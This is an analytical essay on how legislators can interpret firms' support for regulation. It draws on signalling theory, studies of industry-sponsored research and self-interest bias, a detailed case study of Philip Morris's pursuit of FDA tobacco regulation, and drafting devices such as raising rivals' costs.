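Suppose, for example, that the danger of a product lies somewhere between 0 and 1, every level is equally likely, and only the firm knows the true one. The legislator wants a rule whose strictness matches the danger. The firm wants it stricter by 0.1, because strict rules hurt its rivals. If she believed exact figures, the firm would overstate the danger by 0.1, so she cannot trust them. She can believe a report of "low" or "high" if the boundary between them is 0.3. She then sets the strictness at 0.15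 for "low" and 0.65 for "high", the middle of each band. If the danger is exactly 0.3, the firm wants a strictness of 0.4, which is equally far from both. If the danger is lower, the firm prefers the milder rule, and if it is higher, the stricter one, so it gains nothing by lying.

The two bands are unequal because the legislator has reason to fear that this firm will exaggerate. "Low" narrows the danger to less than a third of the range, while "high" leaves more than two thirds of it open. A firm that wanted only 0.05 of extra strictness could use three bands, and one that wanted 0.25 or more could convey nothing. Crawford and Sobel proved more generally that the receiver does better as the two parties' preferences become more alike, provided they settle on the most informative arrangement open to them. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies incorrect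 statements in the proof that these banded equilibria exist and gives a correct proof of the theorem, which was itself right.

The other theory assumes that someone can check the firm's claims. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes these models as ones where people can withhold information but cannot lie. Their best-known application to advice from people with a stake in the outcome is *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986).

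A sceptical listener does well in these models because she assumes the worst about whatever a firm leaves out. If the boiler maker publishes eight of its last ten yearly safety records, she assumes the other two years were dreadful. If one of them was merely poor, the maker does better to publish it, leaving only the worst record hidden. Hiding that record doesn't mislead her, because she already assumes it is dreadful.

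A listener who is not shrewd enough to reason like this can still reach the right decision if informed parties with opposed interests compete to persuade her. When one party leaves out a fact, another has a reason to supply it. This works only if every wrong decision would hurt someone who knows the facts and can present them to her.

Hearings on regulation often fail that condition. The boiler maker's rival will come to argue about the cost of inspections, but a company that inspections would prevent from being founded can't send anyone. The established firms may disagree about other things and still all be content not to mention the effect on new companies. The sceptic's method also has a weakness, because she has to know that a record exists before she can hold a firm's failure to produce it against the firm. A legal duty to keep safety records therefore makes the firm's advice more useful,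 as well as making its boilers safer.

### What researchers have measured

#### Voters who knew only where an industry stood

In *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, Lupia (1994) surveyed Californians who had voted on five complicated, competing ballot measures on insurance reform in 1988. He asked them what was in the measures and where the insurance industry stood on each one. Those who knew little about the measures' contents but knew the industry's position voted within about 2.5 percentage points of well-informed voters on every measure. Those who knew neither were between 8 and 49 points away.

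These figures slightly overstate how well the shortcut works, because the scoring gave credit for some blank answers. With stricter scoring, the gap is 3 to 8 points for voters who knew the industry's position and 11 to 36 points for those who knew nothing, so knowing the industry's position still closed most of the gap.

The shortcut suited this case because insurers and drivers wanted opposite things from a law on premiums. The insurers therefore resembled Firm C, and their position was informative because it was easy to interpret. They spent more than $65 million on the campaign, some of it through organisations that looked like consumer groups, which suggests that they expected their open support to lose them votes. Lupia also compared the shortcut's results with the votes of well-informed people, which does not show whether those people were right about the measures.

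#### Forecasts of what rules would cost

Firms that oppose a rule usually say it will cost too much. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared cost forecasts for 28 rules with later assessments of their actual costs. The total cost forecast was too high for 14 rules and too low for 3.

The forecasts in this result came from regulators, though people sometimes quote it as proof that industry exaggerates. In a 1999 draft of the study, Harrington and colleagues said they left out industry's forecasts because firms may overstate costs for strategic reasons. They counted a regulator's forecast as accurate if the later figure fell within 25 percent of it. Forecasts of total cost were often too high because a rule cut less pollution than regulators expected, so regulators may have overestimated the benefits as well. For rules from the two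 main federal agencies, which cover the environment and workplace safety, regulators underestimated the cost per unit of pollution removed about as often as they overestimated it.

The draft also tested some critics' argument that agencies understate the cost of rules because they have an interest in regulating. The data from the two agencies did not support this argument, though it is plausible.

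Industry's estimates have a weaker record in the few cases where anyone has checked them. Before the United States began trading permits to emit sulphur dioxide, some industry estimates put the cost of cutting emissions as high as $1,500 a ton. By early 1999 a permit for one ton cost about $150. A 1980 consultants' study, using rather crude industry-wide totals, found that the environmental regulator tended to overestimate capital costs and industry overestimated them somewhat more.

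These overestimates need not be dishonest. Regulators and firms both tend to base their forecasts on the price of existing equipment, and cheaper methods often appear once firms have to comply. In one American case, officials expected that a limit on a toxic chemical in cattle would mean destroying at least 17,000 animals. Farmers adapted, and only three cows had to be destroyed. Whatever the cause, firms also say that cheap rules will be ruinously expensive, so a legislator who hears this claim should treat its likelihood ratio as not far from 1. Regulators' figures are also less independent than they look, because most of their cost data comes directly or indirectly from the industry.

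#### Studies that the manufacturer paid for

Medicine has the best measurements of what happens when an interested party supplies the evidence. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) by Lundh and colleagues. They combined 75 papers that compared studies of drugs and medical devices sponsored by the manufacturer with studies that had other sponsors. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

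The manufacturers' studies had favourable results 1.27 times as often as the others and favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often. The reviewers rated the evidence for the first figure as moderate quality and for the second as low quality. They found no more of the usual design flaws in the sponsored studies, which were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment. But the sponsored studies' written conclusions agreed with their results less often. The reviewers concluded that there was an industry bias that the standard checks do not detect.

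The figure of 1.27 does not determine how much a doctor should discount a sponsored study, as some invented numbers show. Suppose an independent trial comes out favourable with probability 0.7 if a drug works and 0.2 if it does not, a ratio of 3.5. If sponsorship raises both probabilities by 27 percent, the ratio is still 3.5 and the doctor should not discount the study at all. If half of all drugs work and all the extra favourable results come from trials of the half that do not, the ratio falls to about 1.6. A favourable trial that would have raised her probability that the drug works from 0.50 to 0.78 then raises it only to 0.61. The review supports some discount because it attributes the gap to bias, but part of the gap could also come from companies choosing to test the drugs they have most reason to believe in.

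*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* raises the same puzzle. Results favoured the sponsor's treatment in 279 of 303 trials that industry alone had funded and in 85 of 106 that it had funded together with others. Results this consistently favourable resemble Firm A's support. But they would be as uninformative as that support only if treatments that don't help patients had produced favourable results just as often, and counting favourable results cannot show whether they did.

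#### How people treat a speaker's interest

Psychologists have also asked whether ordinary people discount interested speakers in the way Bayes' theorem recommends. In an older line of experiments, Frans van Eemeren and colleagues asked people how reasonable they found various personal attacks in a discussion. People thought it less reasonable to question an opponent's motives as soon as he put forward a view than to make a reply that broke no rule of fair discussion. Van Eemeren explained this by saying that the attack breaks a rule against stopping another person from putting forward a view.

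Oaksford and Hahn instead asked how strongly people believed the conclusion after hearing the attack. For one type of attack, they give the example of a man who recommends a company as the best for a job and turns out to be married to its chief executive's daughter. Their experiment varied how reliable the speaker was, how strongly people had believed the claim beforehand, and whether the attack was for or against it. A Bayesian model fitted the answers very well. Attacks that broke van Eemeren's rule influenced people no less than one that did not, although Oaksford and Hahn wanted more experiments before considering this settled.

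Harris, Hsu and Madsen (2012) tested the model on the argument that a policy must be bad because Hitler favoured it. They asked people for the relevant probabilities, used these to calculate how convincing the argument ought to be, and found that people's own ratings came close. Bhatia and Oaksford (2015), in *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem*, repeated van Eemeren's experiment, this time measuring changes in belief. They found people extremely sensitive to whether an attack bore on the truth of the claim, and doubted that jurors could ignore a witness's bad character when a judge told them to.

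These results concern whether people discount in the right direction and in proportion to their own assumptions, but those assumptions can still be too harsh. Madsen and Wong (2023), in *Comparing predictions from the Elaboration Likelihood Model and a Bayesian model*, had 260 people read short dialogues in which a man recommends a purchase to a woman, and estimate how likely she would be to follow his advice. They assumed a starting belief of 0.50. When the man was honest and knew his subject, estimates rose by 0.26 on average. When he meant to deceive and was not an expert, they fell by 0.17 to 0.33, the same as for Firm C. Strong arguments raised estimates by 0.11, and weak ones barely changed them. The speaker's honesty and expertise therefore mattered about three times as much as his arguments.

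It is sensible to distrust someone who means to deceive. A firm with money at stake is usually a milder case, and someone who reacts to it in the same way is treating a financial interest as an intent to deceive.

### Where the numbers come from

The probabilities for the three firms are invented, and in a real dispute they would be guesses, because nobody keeps a list of several hundred rules, sorted into good and bad, that shows which ones a particular firm backed. A legislator can still try a range. Suppose she starts with a probability of 0.5 that a rule is good, and Firm C backs bad rules with probability 0.8 and good ones with a probability anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6. Firm C's support then lowers her probability that the rule is good to between 0.20 and 0.43. If she would vote the same way at both ends of that range, the exact number does not matter. Otherwise, she needs better evidence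 about the rule more than a better theory of the firm.

The example also sorts rules into good and bad without considering how good or bad they are. A legislator who thinks a rule has a 0.33 probability of being good might reasonably vote for it if it is cheap and could prevent a catastrophe, and one who puts the probability at 0.80 might reasonably vote against a rule that would do great harm if it turned out badly.

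Firms choose which rules to back, so it is harder to guess how much their support should count. Hahn and colleagues begin with a simple model in which a speaker's reliability does not depend on whether the claim is true. A firm that chooses its causes breaks this assumption, because it may be honest about most rules but speak up only about the few where it is tempted to mislead. Its general reputation for honesty is then a poor guide to its honesty about the rule in question.

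The choice matters even more when the firm proposes the rule itself. Suppose a legislature could write 100 versions of a rule, of which 50 are good, and that 20 of the good versions and 30 of the bad ones would be profitable for Firm A. If the legislature drafts a version without Firm A's help, and Firm A would endorse any version, its endorsement is no evidence of whether the rule is good. If Firm A instead proposes one of the 50 profitable versions, picked without regard to the public, the chance that the version is good is 20 in 50, or 0.40, down from 0.50. The legislator should therefore be slightly less confident in a rule that Firm A proposes, but not in one that it only endorses.

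Several firms with the same interest provide less evidence than the same number of independent witnesses. If five companies like Firm B back a rule after looking at the same sales figures, the other four endorsements are almost certain once the legislator has heard the first. She should count something closer to one ratio of 4 than multiply all five ratios, which would give odds of 1,024 to 1.

If legislators judge a rule less favourably because Firm C supports it, Firm C will support rules less openly, as the insurers did in California, and may pay other people to speak instead. Its silence, which had a ratio of 3 in the example, is then much weaker evidence.

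Finally, the legislator in the example knew which kind of firm she was dealing with, but outsiders often get this wrong. Suppose she thinks the firm is equally likely to be a B or a C. She should then expect it to back a good rule with probability 0.6, the average of 0.8 and 0.4, and a bad one with probability 0.5. The ratio is 1.2, so the firm's support moves her belief that the rule is good from 0.50 to 0.55.

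## Mixed motives inside a firm and how well outsiders read them

A legislator who cannot tell a Firm B from a Firm C may try to find out the firm's motives. This is difficult because many people work on a company's position, often for different reasons, and outsiders seldom see more than the announcement.

### The firm as a coalition

Richard Cyert and James March, who studied how businesses make decisions, argued in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) that only individuals, not groups, have goals. They described a firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and others who want different things and bargain over what the firm will do. The bargaining seldom resolves their disagreements, but members settle on a course of action that each can accept. The firm also deals with conflicting goals at different times, perhaps pleasing customers one month and cutting costs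 the next.

Suppose the boiler maker's engineers want yearly inspections because they have seen cracked boilers. The sales director wants them because the rival's boilers would fail them, and the company's lawyer thinks an inspection certificate would help in court. The chief executive hopes people will remember him for making boilers safe. All four sign the same letter to the legislature. Each motive is a true answer to why the company wants inspections, and proving one does not refute the others.

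Different people may also be responsible for different clauses. The engineers might choose how often boilers are inspected, while the sales director asks for a pressure test that the rival's boilers would fail. The person who speaks for the company may know little about either. Amodei, for example, said he had not read his own company's draft of a federal AI bill. A chief executive's sincerity is therefore weak evidence about a clause that someone else wrote.

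The effect of a rule on profits is often small or hard to predict, and several positions may be about equally profitable, which gives executives room to follow their convictions. But owners can dismiss managers, and a company cannot keep taking positions that lose it money, so it is unlikely to campaign for a rule that would ruin it.

### Removing one motive at a time

One way to understand a claim about a firm's motives is to ask whether the firm would still back the rule if it stood to gain nothing, and whether it would still back the rule if nobody in the firm believed in it. The two answers can combine in four ways.

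| Would back the rule without the profit | Would back the rule without the principle | What moved the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The principle |
| No | Yes | The profit |
| Yes | Yes | Either motive was enough |
| No | No | The firm needed both |

The accusation that a firm "only" wants a rule for the money is true only if profit was its sole motive. Sometimes a firm is moved by both profit and principle, and either would have been enough. A critic can then show that the firm would have backed the rule for profit alone, a defender can show that it would have done so on principle alone, and both are right. Removing one motive at a time in a thought experiment also makes it look as if neither mattered, because the firm would still back the rule unless both were removed.

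An outsider can look for situations in which one motive was missing. The boiler maker may have backed inspections before its own boilers could pass them, or in a country where it sells nothing. A legislator can also create such a situation by offering an amendment under which the state would pay to bring any maker's boilers up to standard. The inspections would protect the public just as well, but the maker would no longer gain customers from its rival. If it then lost interest in the bill, its support had depended on the profit. If it kept campaigning, either principle was enough to motivate it or it would gain in some way she had missed. This test is harder to run on past decisions, such as DuPont's support for limits on the ozone-destroying chemicals it made.

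The answers matter a great deal for how much credit the firm deserves, but they matter less for how likely the legislator should think it is that the rule is good. That depends on whether the firm would have backed the rule if the rule had been bad. Suppose the founder of the boiler company sincerely believes that inspections save lives and would go on believing it whatever the accident records showed. He would campaign for inspections even without any profit, but he would campaign just as hard if they were useless. His support therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, like Firm A's. Firm B cares only about sales, but its support is better evidence because its sales depend on safety. A sincere supporter's backing is informative only if he has looked at the evidence fairly.

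### Sincerity does not remove bias

Self-serving bias is an honest tendency to judge whatever benefits oneself as fair or true. In one experiment, people judged the fair pay for ten hours of work when another worker had received $25 for seven hours. They thought $35.24 was fair when they imagined working the ten hours themselves, and $30.29 when the other person had worked them.

Babcock and Loewenstein's *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997) reviews experiments they ran with colleagues on why people with the same information fail to settle disputes. The researchers used a Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. They randomly assigned one person in each pair to be the plaintiff and the other to be the defendant, and gave both the same testimony. Before negotiating, each person privately guessed what a judge had awarded and said what settlement would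 be fair. Accurate guesses earned a bonus, so people had no reason to bluff. The plaintiffs' guesses were still about $14,500 higher on average than the defendants', and pairs whose guesses were further apart were less likely to settle.

The bias seems to arise while people read the testimony. When participants knew their role before reading it, the gap between the two sides' guesses was about $18,600, and 28 percent of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their role only afterwards, the gap was about $6,900, and 6 percent failed to settle. Those who read it before learning their role apparently noticed more of what helped the other side.

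Reading a description of the bias made participants more inclined to expect it in their opponents but did not change their own guesses. Asking participants to list the weaknesses in their own case cut the gap from about $21,800 to about $4,700, and the share of pairs that failed to settle from 35 percent to 4 percent.

Thompson and Loewenstein found much the same in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (1992). They had people bargain in a simulated wage dispute, under the threat of a strike that would cost both sides money. Each side's idea of a fair outcome favoured its own interest, and the size of this bias strongly predicted how long the strikes lasted. Babcock and Loewenstein describe a case outside the laboratory, in which teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania compared local salaries with those in neighbouring districts but tended to choose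 the districts that suited them.

The participants in the Texas experiments had held their roles for less than an hour, with only small sums at stake. An engineer at the boiler company has known for years which side he is on, and he already knows what his employer sells when he reads an accident report. His bias could well be larger than theirs, although he also knows far more about boilers than they knew about road accidents, and nobody has measured the net effect. His sincerity therefore rules out lying but does little to show that he is right.

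The experiments also suggest that legislators could ask a company that proposes a rule to submit the best case against it, including the evidence its own staff found least convenient. They should likewise ask the rule's opponents to submit the best case for it. A company may deliberately write a weak case, which will do little good, but one that is honestly biased may learn something from the exercise.

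### Philip Morris asks for regulation

Outsiders rarely get to compare their guesses about a company's motives with its own files. Tobacco is an exception, because a 1998 settlement between the cigarette companies and 46 American states led to the release of millions of internal documents. McDaniel and Malone (2005), in *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*, found about 3,000 that were relevant to why the company sought regulation it had fought in court. In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and food safety in the United States, claimed the power to regulate cigarettes. Philip Morris and four other manufacturers sued. In March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never given the FDA that power, and the same year Philip Morris began asking Congress to grant it.

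#### What the company said and what it wrote down

In a letter to legislators, Philip Morris acknowledged that critics doubted its motives. It gave what it called a simple reason for wanting regulation, which was that regulation would make tobacco policy more stable and consistent, and more predictable for the company. The company settled on this explanation after commissioning 12 focus groups to discuss possible ones. McDaniel and Malone report that the participants found business reasons more believable than moral ones.

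Stability may still have been one of the company's real reasons. But people often treat an admission of self-interest as a kind of confession, and the company made this one partly because it would be well received.

Inside the company, executives talked more about reputation. In March 2001 Steve Parrish, a senior vice president, told the board that government regulation was part of a plan to have the public see Philip Morris as a normal, legitimate corporation. The company's polling that month found that 50 percent of adults viewed it unfavourably, but only 35 percent did once they knew it supported FDA regulation. Executives also thought that some regulation was inevitable and that a Republican Congress would pass a milder version than a later Democratic one. Mark Berlind, a company lawyer, had recommended seeking regulation as early as 1998, in a memo that the tobacco-document researcher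 Anne Landman later quoted. He wanted to preserve a system in which adults could choose to accept the risks of smoking.

*What Is Our Story?* (McDaniel and Malone, 2015) describes how employees disagreed when a cigarette maker's management replaced a corporate story about market success with one about responsibility. Some worried that responsibility would hurt profits. Others took the new story seriously enough to suggest radical ways of preventing young people from smoking, which the company did not adopt. An earlier study, *The Big Why* (McDaniel and Malone, 2012), describes the company's failed attempt to work out its value to society. That attempt is hard to explain as a plan to sell more cigarettes next year.

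The files also show that in early 2000 the staff of Senator Bill Frist were drafting an FDA bill that would have repealed a clause in an older law. The clause made federal law override state warning-label requirements, and courts had read it as also blocking some lawsuits against cigarette companies. Philip Morris's chief lobbyist, John Scruggs, told the staff that the company would do everything in its power to kill any bill that repealed the clause. So, at least in 2000, the company would support regulation only if this protection stayed in place. Concern for smokers' health cannot have been enough by itself to make the company support regulation, because smoking was just as dangerous in 1996, when Philip Morris was fighting regulation in its lawsuit against the FDA.

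Outsiders would have struggled to learn even the company's position. In 2001 it favoured two bills, one by Frist and one by Representative Tom Davis, but tried to hide this to avoid seeming to dictate to Congress. Parrish told a newspaper that the company did not back the Davis bill, while its public relations firm appears to have been preparing talking points for Davis to use. Anyone who believed Parrish would have been looking for the motives behind a position the company did not hold.

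#### What the company got

The campaign ended with the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, which President Obama signed in June 2009. He presented it as a victory over decades of tobacco lobbying. The Washington Examiner's *Obama teams with Philip Morris to beat 'tobacco industry'* (2009) pointed out that the country's largest tobacco company had championed the bill for years and advertised its support on its home page the next day.

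The company had got only some of what it wanted in 2001. The left-hand column comes from McDaniel and Malone's descriptions of the company's public proposals and internal lists.

| What Philip Morris wanted around 2001 | What the 2009 Act did |
|---|---|
| No power for the FDA to remove all nicotine | Let the FDA reduce nicotine, but not to zero |
| No changes that would make cigarettes taste unappealing | Included no such limit |
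| Text-only warnings on a quarter of the pack | Required picture warnings on half of the front and back |
| Continued use of words such as "light" | Banned them unless the FDA approved the claim |
| Approval of lower-risk products by their effect on individual smokers | Required the FDA to consider the whole population, including people who might start smoking |
| A separate category for products that reduce exposure to toxins | Created one |
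| Survival of the pre-emption clause | Kept it, but let states restrict when, where and how companies advertise cigarettes |

The Act's supporters in public-health groups said that it had dropped the loopholes in the 2001 bills and that Philip Morris had come to support a stronger law.

Critics drew the opposite conclusion from the company's support. In UCSF's *Study shows Philip Morris pursued tobacco regulation to enhance its image* (2005), Malone warned against any FDA bill that the world's largest tobacco company found palatable. She was particularly concerned that people would come to believe cigarettes could be safe. The company's own research indicated that 63 percent of the public thought FDA regulation would have that effect. Barker (2009), in *Thank You for Regulating*, studied a nearly identical earlier bill and called it the latest example of big business capturing regulation.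 He objected that it exempted menthol from a ban on flavourings, stopped the FDA from raising the buying age above 18 and would overload an already struggling agency. He quotes a doctor who had suggested renaming it the "Marlboro Protection Act", after the company's leading brand.

Competitors agreed with the doctor. A spokesman for R.J. Reynolds, the second-largest manufacturer, told Convenience Store News (*Where There's Smoke, There's Ire*) that the bill was the most anti-competitive Congress had passed in decades. Investor's Business Daily reported in 2009 that Philip Morris had about 51 percent of the American market and Reynolds about 28 percent. Limits on advertising and new products would probably hurt Reynolds more, since customers already knew Philip Morris's Marlboro brand.

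Outsiders could reasonably infer from the market that the firm wanted a competitive advantage, but that motive does not stand out in the files. McDaniel and Malone's summary of their findings covers image, legitimacy and lawsuits, and does not mention competitors. Executives may have valued the advantage without writing much about it, particularly since their lawyers would have advised them not to. The documents are therefore better evidence that the other motives existed than that this one was absent.

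#### What has happened since

The Act removed most flavoured cigarettes from shops in 2009 and the word "light" from packs in 2010. Other parts have moved slowly. The FDA proposed a ban on menthol cigarettes in 2022 and withdrew the proposal in January 2025. That same month it proposed cutting the nicotine in cigarettes to a level that would make them much less addictive, a power it would not have had without the Act. At the start of 2025, more than 15 years after Congress required picture warnings, lawsuits by R.J. Reynolds and others were still keeping them off packs. The FDA never got the power to raise the buying age, but Congress raised it to 21 in 2019.

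The category for reduced exposure worked much as Philip Morris had hoped. In 2020 the FDA allowed Philip Morris International, by then a separate company, to advertise that a device that heats tobacco instead of burning it exposes smokers to fewer harmful chemicals, but refused to let the company say that the device reduced the risk of disease.

Smoking among American adults fell from about 21 percent in 2009 to about 12 percent in 2022. It had been falling for decades, and taxes, smoking bans and electronic cigarettes all contributed, so the Act explains only part of the decline, and nobody can say exactly how much. The critics were right that the Act would protect cigarettes from an outright ban and give the company useful legal categories. But judges, rival companies and successive administrations caused the long delays over menthol and the warnings, and someone studying Philip Morris's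 motives in 2001 could hardly have foreseen that.

### How observers treat motives

The Philip Morris files show how complicated a company's reasons can be. Psychologists have studied how people respond when they know, or think they know, that someone has something to gain.

#### Allegations against scientists

In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) gave people scientific claims, such as that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. Most were invented or obscure, so that nobody would already have a firm opinion. Some claims came with a criticism, and people rated each claim from 1 (strongly favour) to 6 (strongly oppose). The table shows how far the criticisms moved ratings against a claim, first for 439 students and then for 199 adults from across the country.

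| Criticism | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a serious flaw, such as no control group | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| The scientist fabricated data in this study | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| The scientist fabricated data in an earlier paper | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| The scientist had a financial conflict of interest | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| The scientist's university had low standards | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Other researchers considered the scientist sloppy | 0.15 | 0.12 |

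A conflict of interest did as much damage as a fatal flaw in the study, and the differences among the effects of the first four criticisms were not statistically reliable. This is odd if people are trying to work out whether the claim is true. A cancer study without a control group supports almost nothing, whoever paid for it, but a scientist who has consulted for the manufacturer for eight years may still have run an excellent study.

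Some discount was still reasonable, because people knew nothing about the foot powder except what the scientist had said, and Aikin's point about testimony applies in that situation. The experiment cannot show how much they would have discounted a claim with strong independent support, where the scientist's interest ought to matter much less. In practice, people allege conflicts of interest even against well-supported claims. Barnes and colleagues cite a finding that 91 percent of anti-vaccine websites allege conflicts of interest in medicine, although the evidence for the main vaccines is overwhelming. They also mention an earlier survey with a different result, in which scientists thought the quality of a researcher's methods mattered much more than who had paid for the work.

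People were far less bothered by incompetence, though it is at least as good a reason to doubt a result. If the same is true of companies, critics will persuade more people by saying that a company will profit from a rule than by saying that its engineers have misjudged the danger, even when it is the second criticism that is true.

#### Overestimating self-interest

People also tend to exaggerate how much others act on their interests. Tyler, Lind and Huo (1999) summarise research by the psychologists Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner as showing this. In one of Miller and Ratner's studies, published in 1998, students said whether they would give blood, either for $15 or for nothing. The payment raised the share who were willing by about 10 percentage points. Students who guessed their peers' answers expected a difference of about 30 points, mainly because they greatly underestimated how many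 would give blood for nothing. Other studies in the series found that people also exaggerated how much their peers' opinions on public questions depended on what those peers stood to gain.

Miller (2001), in *The norm of self-interest*, argues that the belief that self-interest is a powerful motive helps to confirm itself. In his account, people in Western cultures think self-interest both is and ought to be a powerful motive, so they talk and act as if they cared more about material gain than they do. In a philosophical discussion, *Understanding the norm of self-interest*, Ylikoski (2022) describes this belief as a widely accepted "pseudo-scientific folk theory".

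This helps explain the Philip Morris focus groups. If listeners expect selfish reasons, a company has an incentive to offer them, whatever its actual reasons are. Some executives who care about safety probably tell their investors that safety is good for business, and an outsider who finds the investor presentation will think he has uncovered the real motive.

The blood donors were individual students, though, and a company has shareholders, sales targets and managers whose pay depends on profits. Self-interest surely explains more of what companies do than of students' decisions about giving blood. The study is a good reason to doubt our intuitions about how strong self-interest is, but it does not measure how far off those intuitions are for firms.

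#### Good deeds that bring a profit

Observers can be harsher on a mixed motive than on a selfish one. Newman and Cain (2014), in *Tainted Altruism*, told people about a man who volunteered at a woman's workplace because he wanted to win her affection. Some read that she worked in a coffee shop and others that she worked in a homeless shelter. On a scale from 1 to 9, people rated his morality 5.62 when he served coffee and 4.75 when he helped the homeless. A third group, who read both stories, rated him about the same in each and recognized that helping at the shelter did more good.

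In another of their experiments, people imagined that they ran a charity and chose between two fundraisers. One took a fixed fee of $10,000. The other ran a business that took 5 percent of what it raised but would often bring in more for the charity. On average, people gave up about $173,000 of the charity's money before they would hire the second one, compared with about $59,000 when they imagined running a corporation raising money from investors. A legislator who turns down a useful rule because a company would profit from it is making a similar choice.

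Newman and Cain thought the explanation lay in what people compare the act with. A profitable good deed makes people imagine the same deed done unselfishly, but a purely selfish act doesn't make them think of charity at all. They tested this with a story about a businessman who wanted to improve his company's reputation. People liked him less when he gave millions to charity (5.70) than when he spent the money on advertising (6.34), though the difference was just short of statistical significance. When the story added that he could have spent the money the other way, people liked him more for giving to charity (6.53) than for advertising (5.49).

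Alcala, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *The tainted altruism effect*, replicated the businessman and fundraiser experiments in a preregistered study of 501 people roughly representative of the United States. They found a larger effect than the original, with ratings of 5.28 for charity and 6.76 for advertising, and the same reversal after the reminder.

Hafenbrädl (2026) offers a fuller explanation in *Social Rewards Protection Theory*. He argues that people reserve praise and trust for good deeds that involve sacrifice, and regard anyone who claims these rewards without making a sacrifice as a cheat. If so, admitting the benefit should remove the penalty. With 798 participants, he first reproduced the original gap between the coffee shop and the homeless shelter. He then changed the story so that the volunteer admitted to the woman at the start that he was only there because he wanted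 a date. The gap disappeared, with ratings of 5.09 for the coffee shop and 5.07 for the shelter. In a further experiment, people thought worse of a resort owner who cleaned up a beach and advertised it than of one who cleaned it up without advertising it, even though both made the same amount of money.

People seem to penalize a company that wants regulation when it claims public spirit while hiding what it stands to gain. That is a judgement about the company's honesty, and it may well be fair. But it can lead to bad choices. In the fundraiser experiment, people who disapproved of the person were willing to accept a worse result for the cause. To avoid the same mistake, a legislator can use Newman and Cain's reminder and ask what else the company could have done with its lobbying budget. In many industries, it would probably have fought every rule.

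### How accurate outsiders can expect to be

Nobody seems to have checked outsiders' explanations of companies' political positions against internal records for a large sample of companies. Any estimate of how accurate these explanations are is therefore partly a guess, but their accuracy clearly depends on exactly what the outsider claims.

How often a cynic is right about firms' motives depends on exactly what he claims. Suppose that 100 firms back various rules, and all of them stand to gain. Profit alone moved 60 of them and principle alone moved 10. Either motive would have been enough for another 20, and the last 10 needed both. A cynic who says of every firm that it only wants the money will be right 60 times. If he says instead that the firm would not have backed the rule without the profit, he will be right 70 times, and if he says that the profit would have been enough, 80 times.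 If he says only that the firm stood to gain, he will always be right. He could get any of these scores without knowing anything about a particular firm, so a good record of cynical guesses doesn't show that someone can tell firms' motives apart.

Outsiders can usually judge the last and most modest claim well, because they can work it out from prices, market shares and the text of the rule. They will be less able to tell which gain mattered most to the firm's leaders. Reynolds had every reason to study Philip Morris closely, yet it stressed a competitive advantage that appears much less in the files than reputation and lawsuits do. It is harder still to tell whether the gain was decisive, and outsiders will usually need either leaked documents or an amendment that tests the firm. They probably judge sincerity not much better than chance. The firm's own executives may not know whether they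 are sincere either, since the plaintiffs in the Texas experiment did not know that they were biased.

Outsiders are also likely to err towards seeing too much self-interest. In the experiments, people overestimated self-interest, gave an allegation of it as much weight as a fatal flaw in the evidence, and marked down good deeds that benefited the doer. An outsider who feels sure that a company's public reasons are a pretence should therefore be somewhat less sure. But when a company hides what it is doing, as Philip Morris did with the Davis bill, outsiders may underestimate how hard it is working for its own interests.

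In 2001 a careful observer could have predicted from market shares alone that Philip Morris would like a law that made it harder to advertise and to launch new brands. By 2009 Congress had removed the bill's protection for taste, banned the word "light" and doubled the size of the warnings the company had wanted. The observer would probably not have predicted that Philip Morris would still support the bill after those changes, and he would have had to read the bill to judge it.

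## How a firm's interest gets into the text of a rule

A reader who knows what a firm wants from a rule still has to recognise the wording that would achieve it. Five drafting devices are worth checking for in any bill a firm supports.

### Five devices to look for

Some rules cost every firm about the same amount, whatever its size. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains why a dominant firm might welcome such a cost even though it has to pay it too. Economists already had a theory in which a dominant firm drives out competitors by selling at a loss until they give up. Salop and Scheffman pointed out that raising competitors' costs is cheaper, because the dominant firm does not have to lose money first. It also gains even if its competitors survive, because they produce less and it can charge more. One of their examples is a mandatory product standard that shuts out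 rivals and costs the dominant firm almost nothing.

In their model, the firm profits if the rule raises the market price by more than it raises the firm's own cost per unit. Suppose legislators require every boiler maker to buy a $200,000 safety certificate each year. A large maker that sells 10,000 boilers a year pays $20 a boiler for it, while five small makers that sell 200 each pay $1,000 a boiler. The small makers earn only $300 a boiler before that cost, so all five close. If the price then rises by $50, the large maker takes in an extra $500,000 on its existing sales and is $300,000 better off after paying for its certificate. It may also win the small makers' customers. If the price rises by only $10, it loses $100,000 on its existing sales.

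The price rises most when buyers cannot easily do without the product. Salop and Scheffman also found that a rule can sometimes raise a whole industry's profits, even if it burdens every firm equally, as long as newcomers cannot get in. So when all the established firms support a rule, they may all be gaining from it. Their model dealt with costs that rise with output. *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, by Hviid and Olczak, later extended the theory to fixed costs like the certificate.

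A firm's interest can show in wording that imposes a duty on each company or each product, such as a yearly audit or a test for every model, regardless of how much the company sells or how dangerous its products are. Buyers in the example pay at least $500,000 more a year, but they still benefit overall if the certificate prevents harm worth more than that.

A rule can also require a particular technology. This guarantees sales for whoever makes the equipment and gives firms that have already installed it an advantage over those that have not. Suppliers of whatever the equipment works with also gain. Laws seldom name a brand, so the sign of such a requirement is more often a definition or formula that only one method can satisfy. A reader can check for one by asking whether a firm that reached the same result another way would be breaking the rule.

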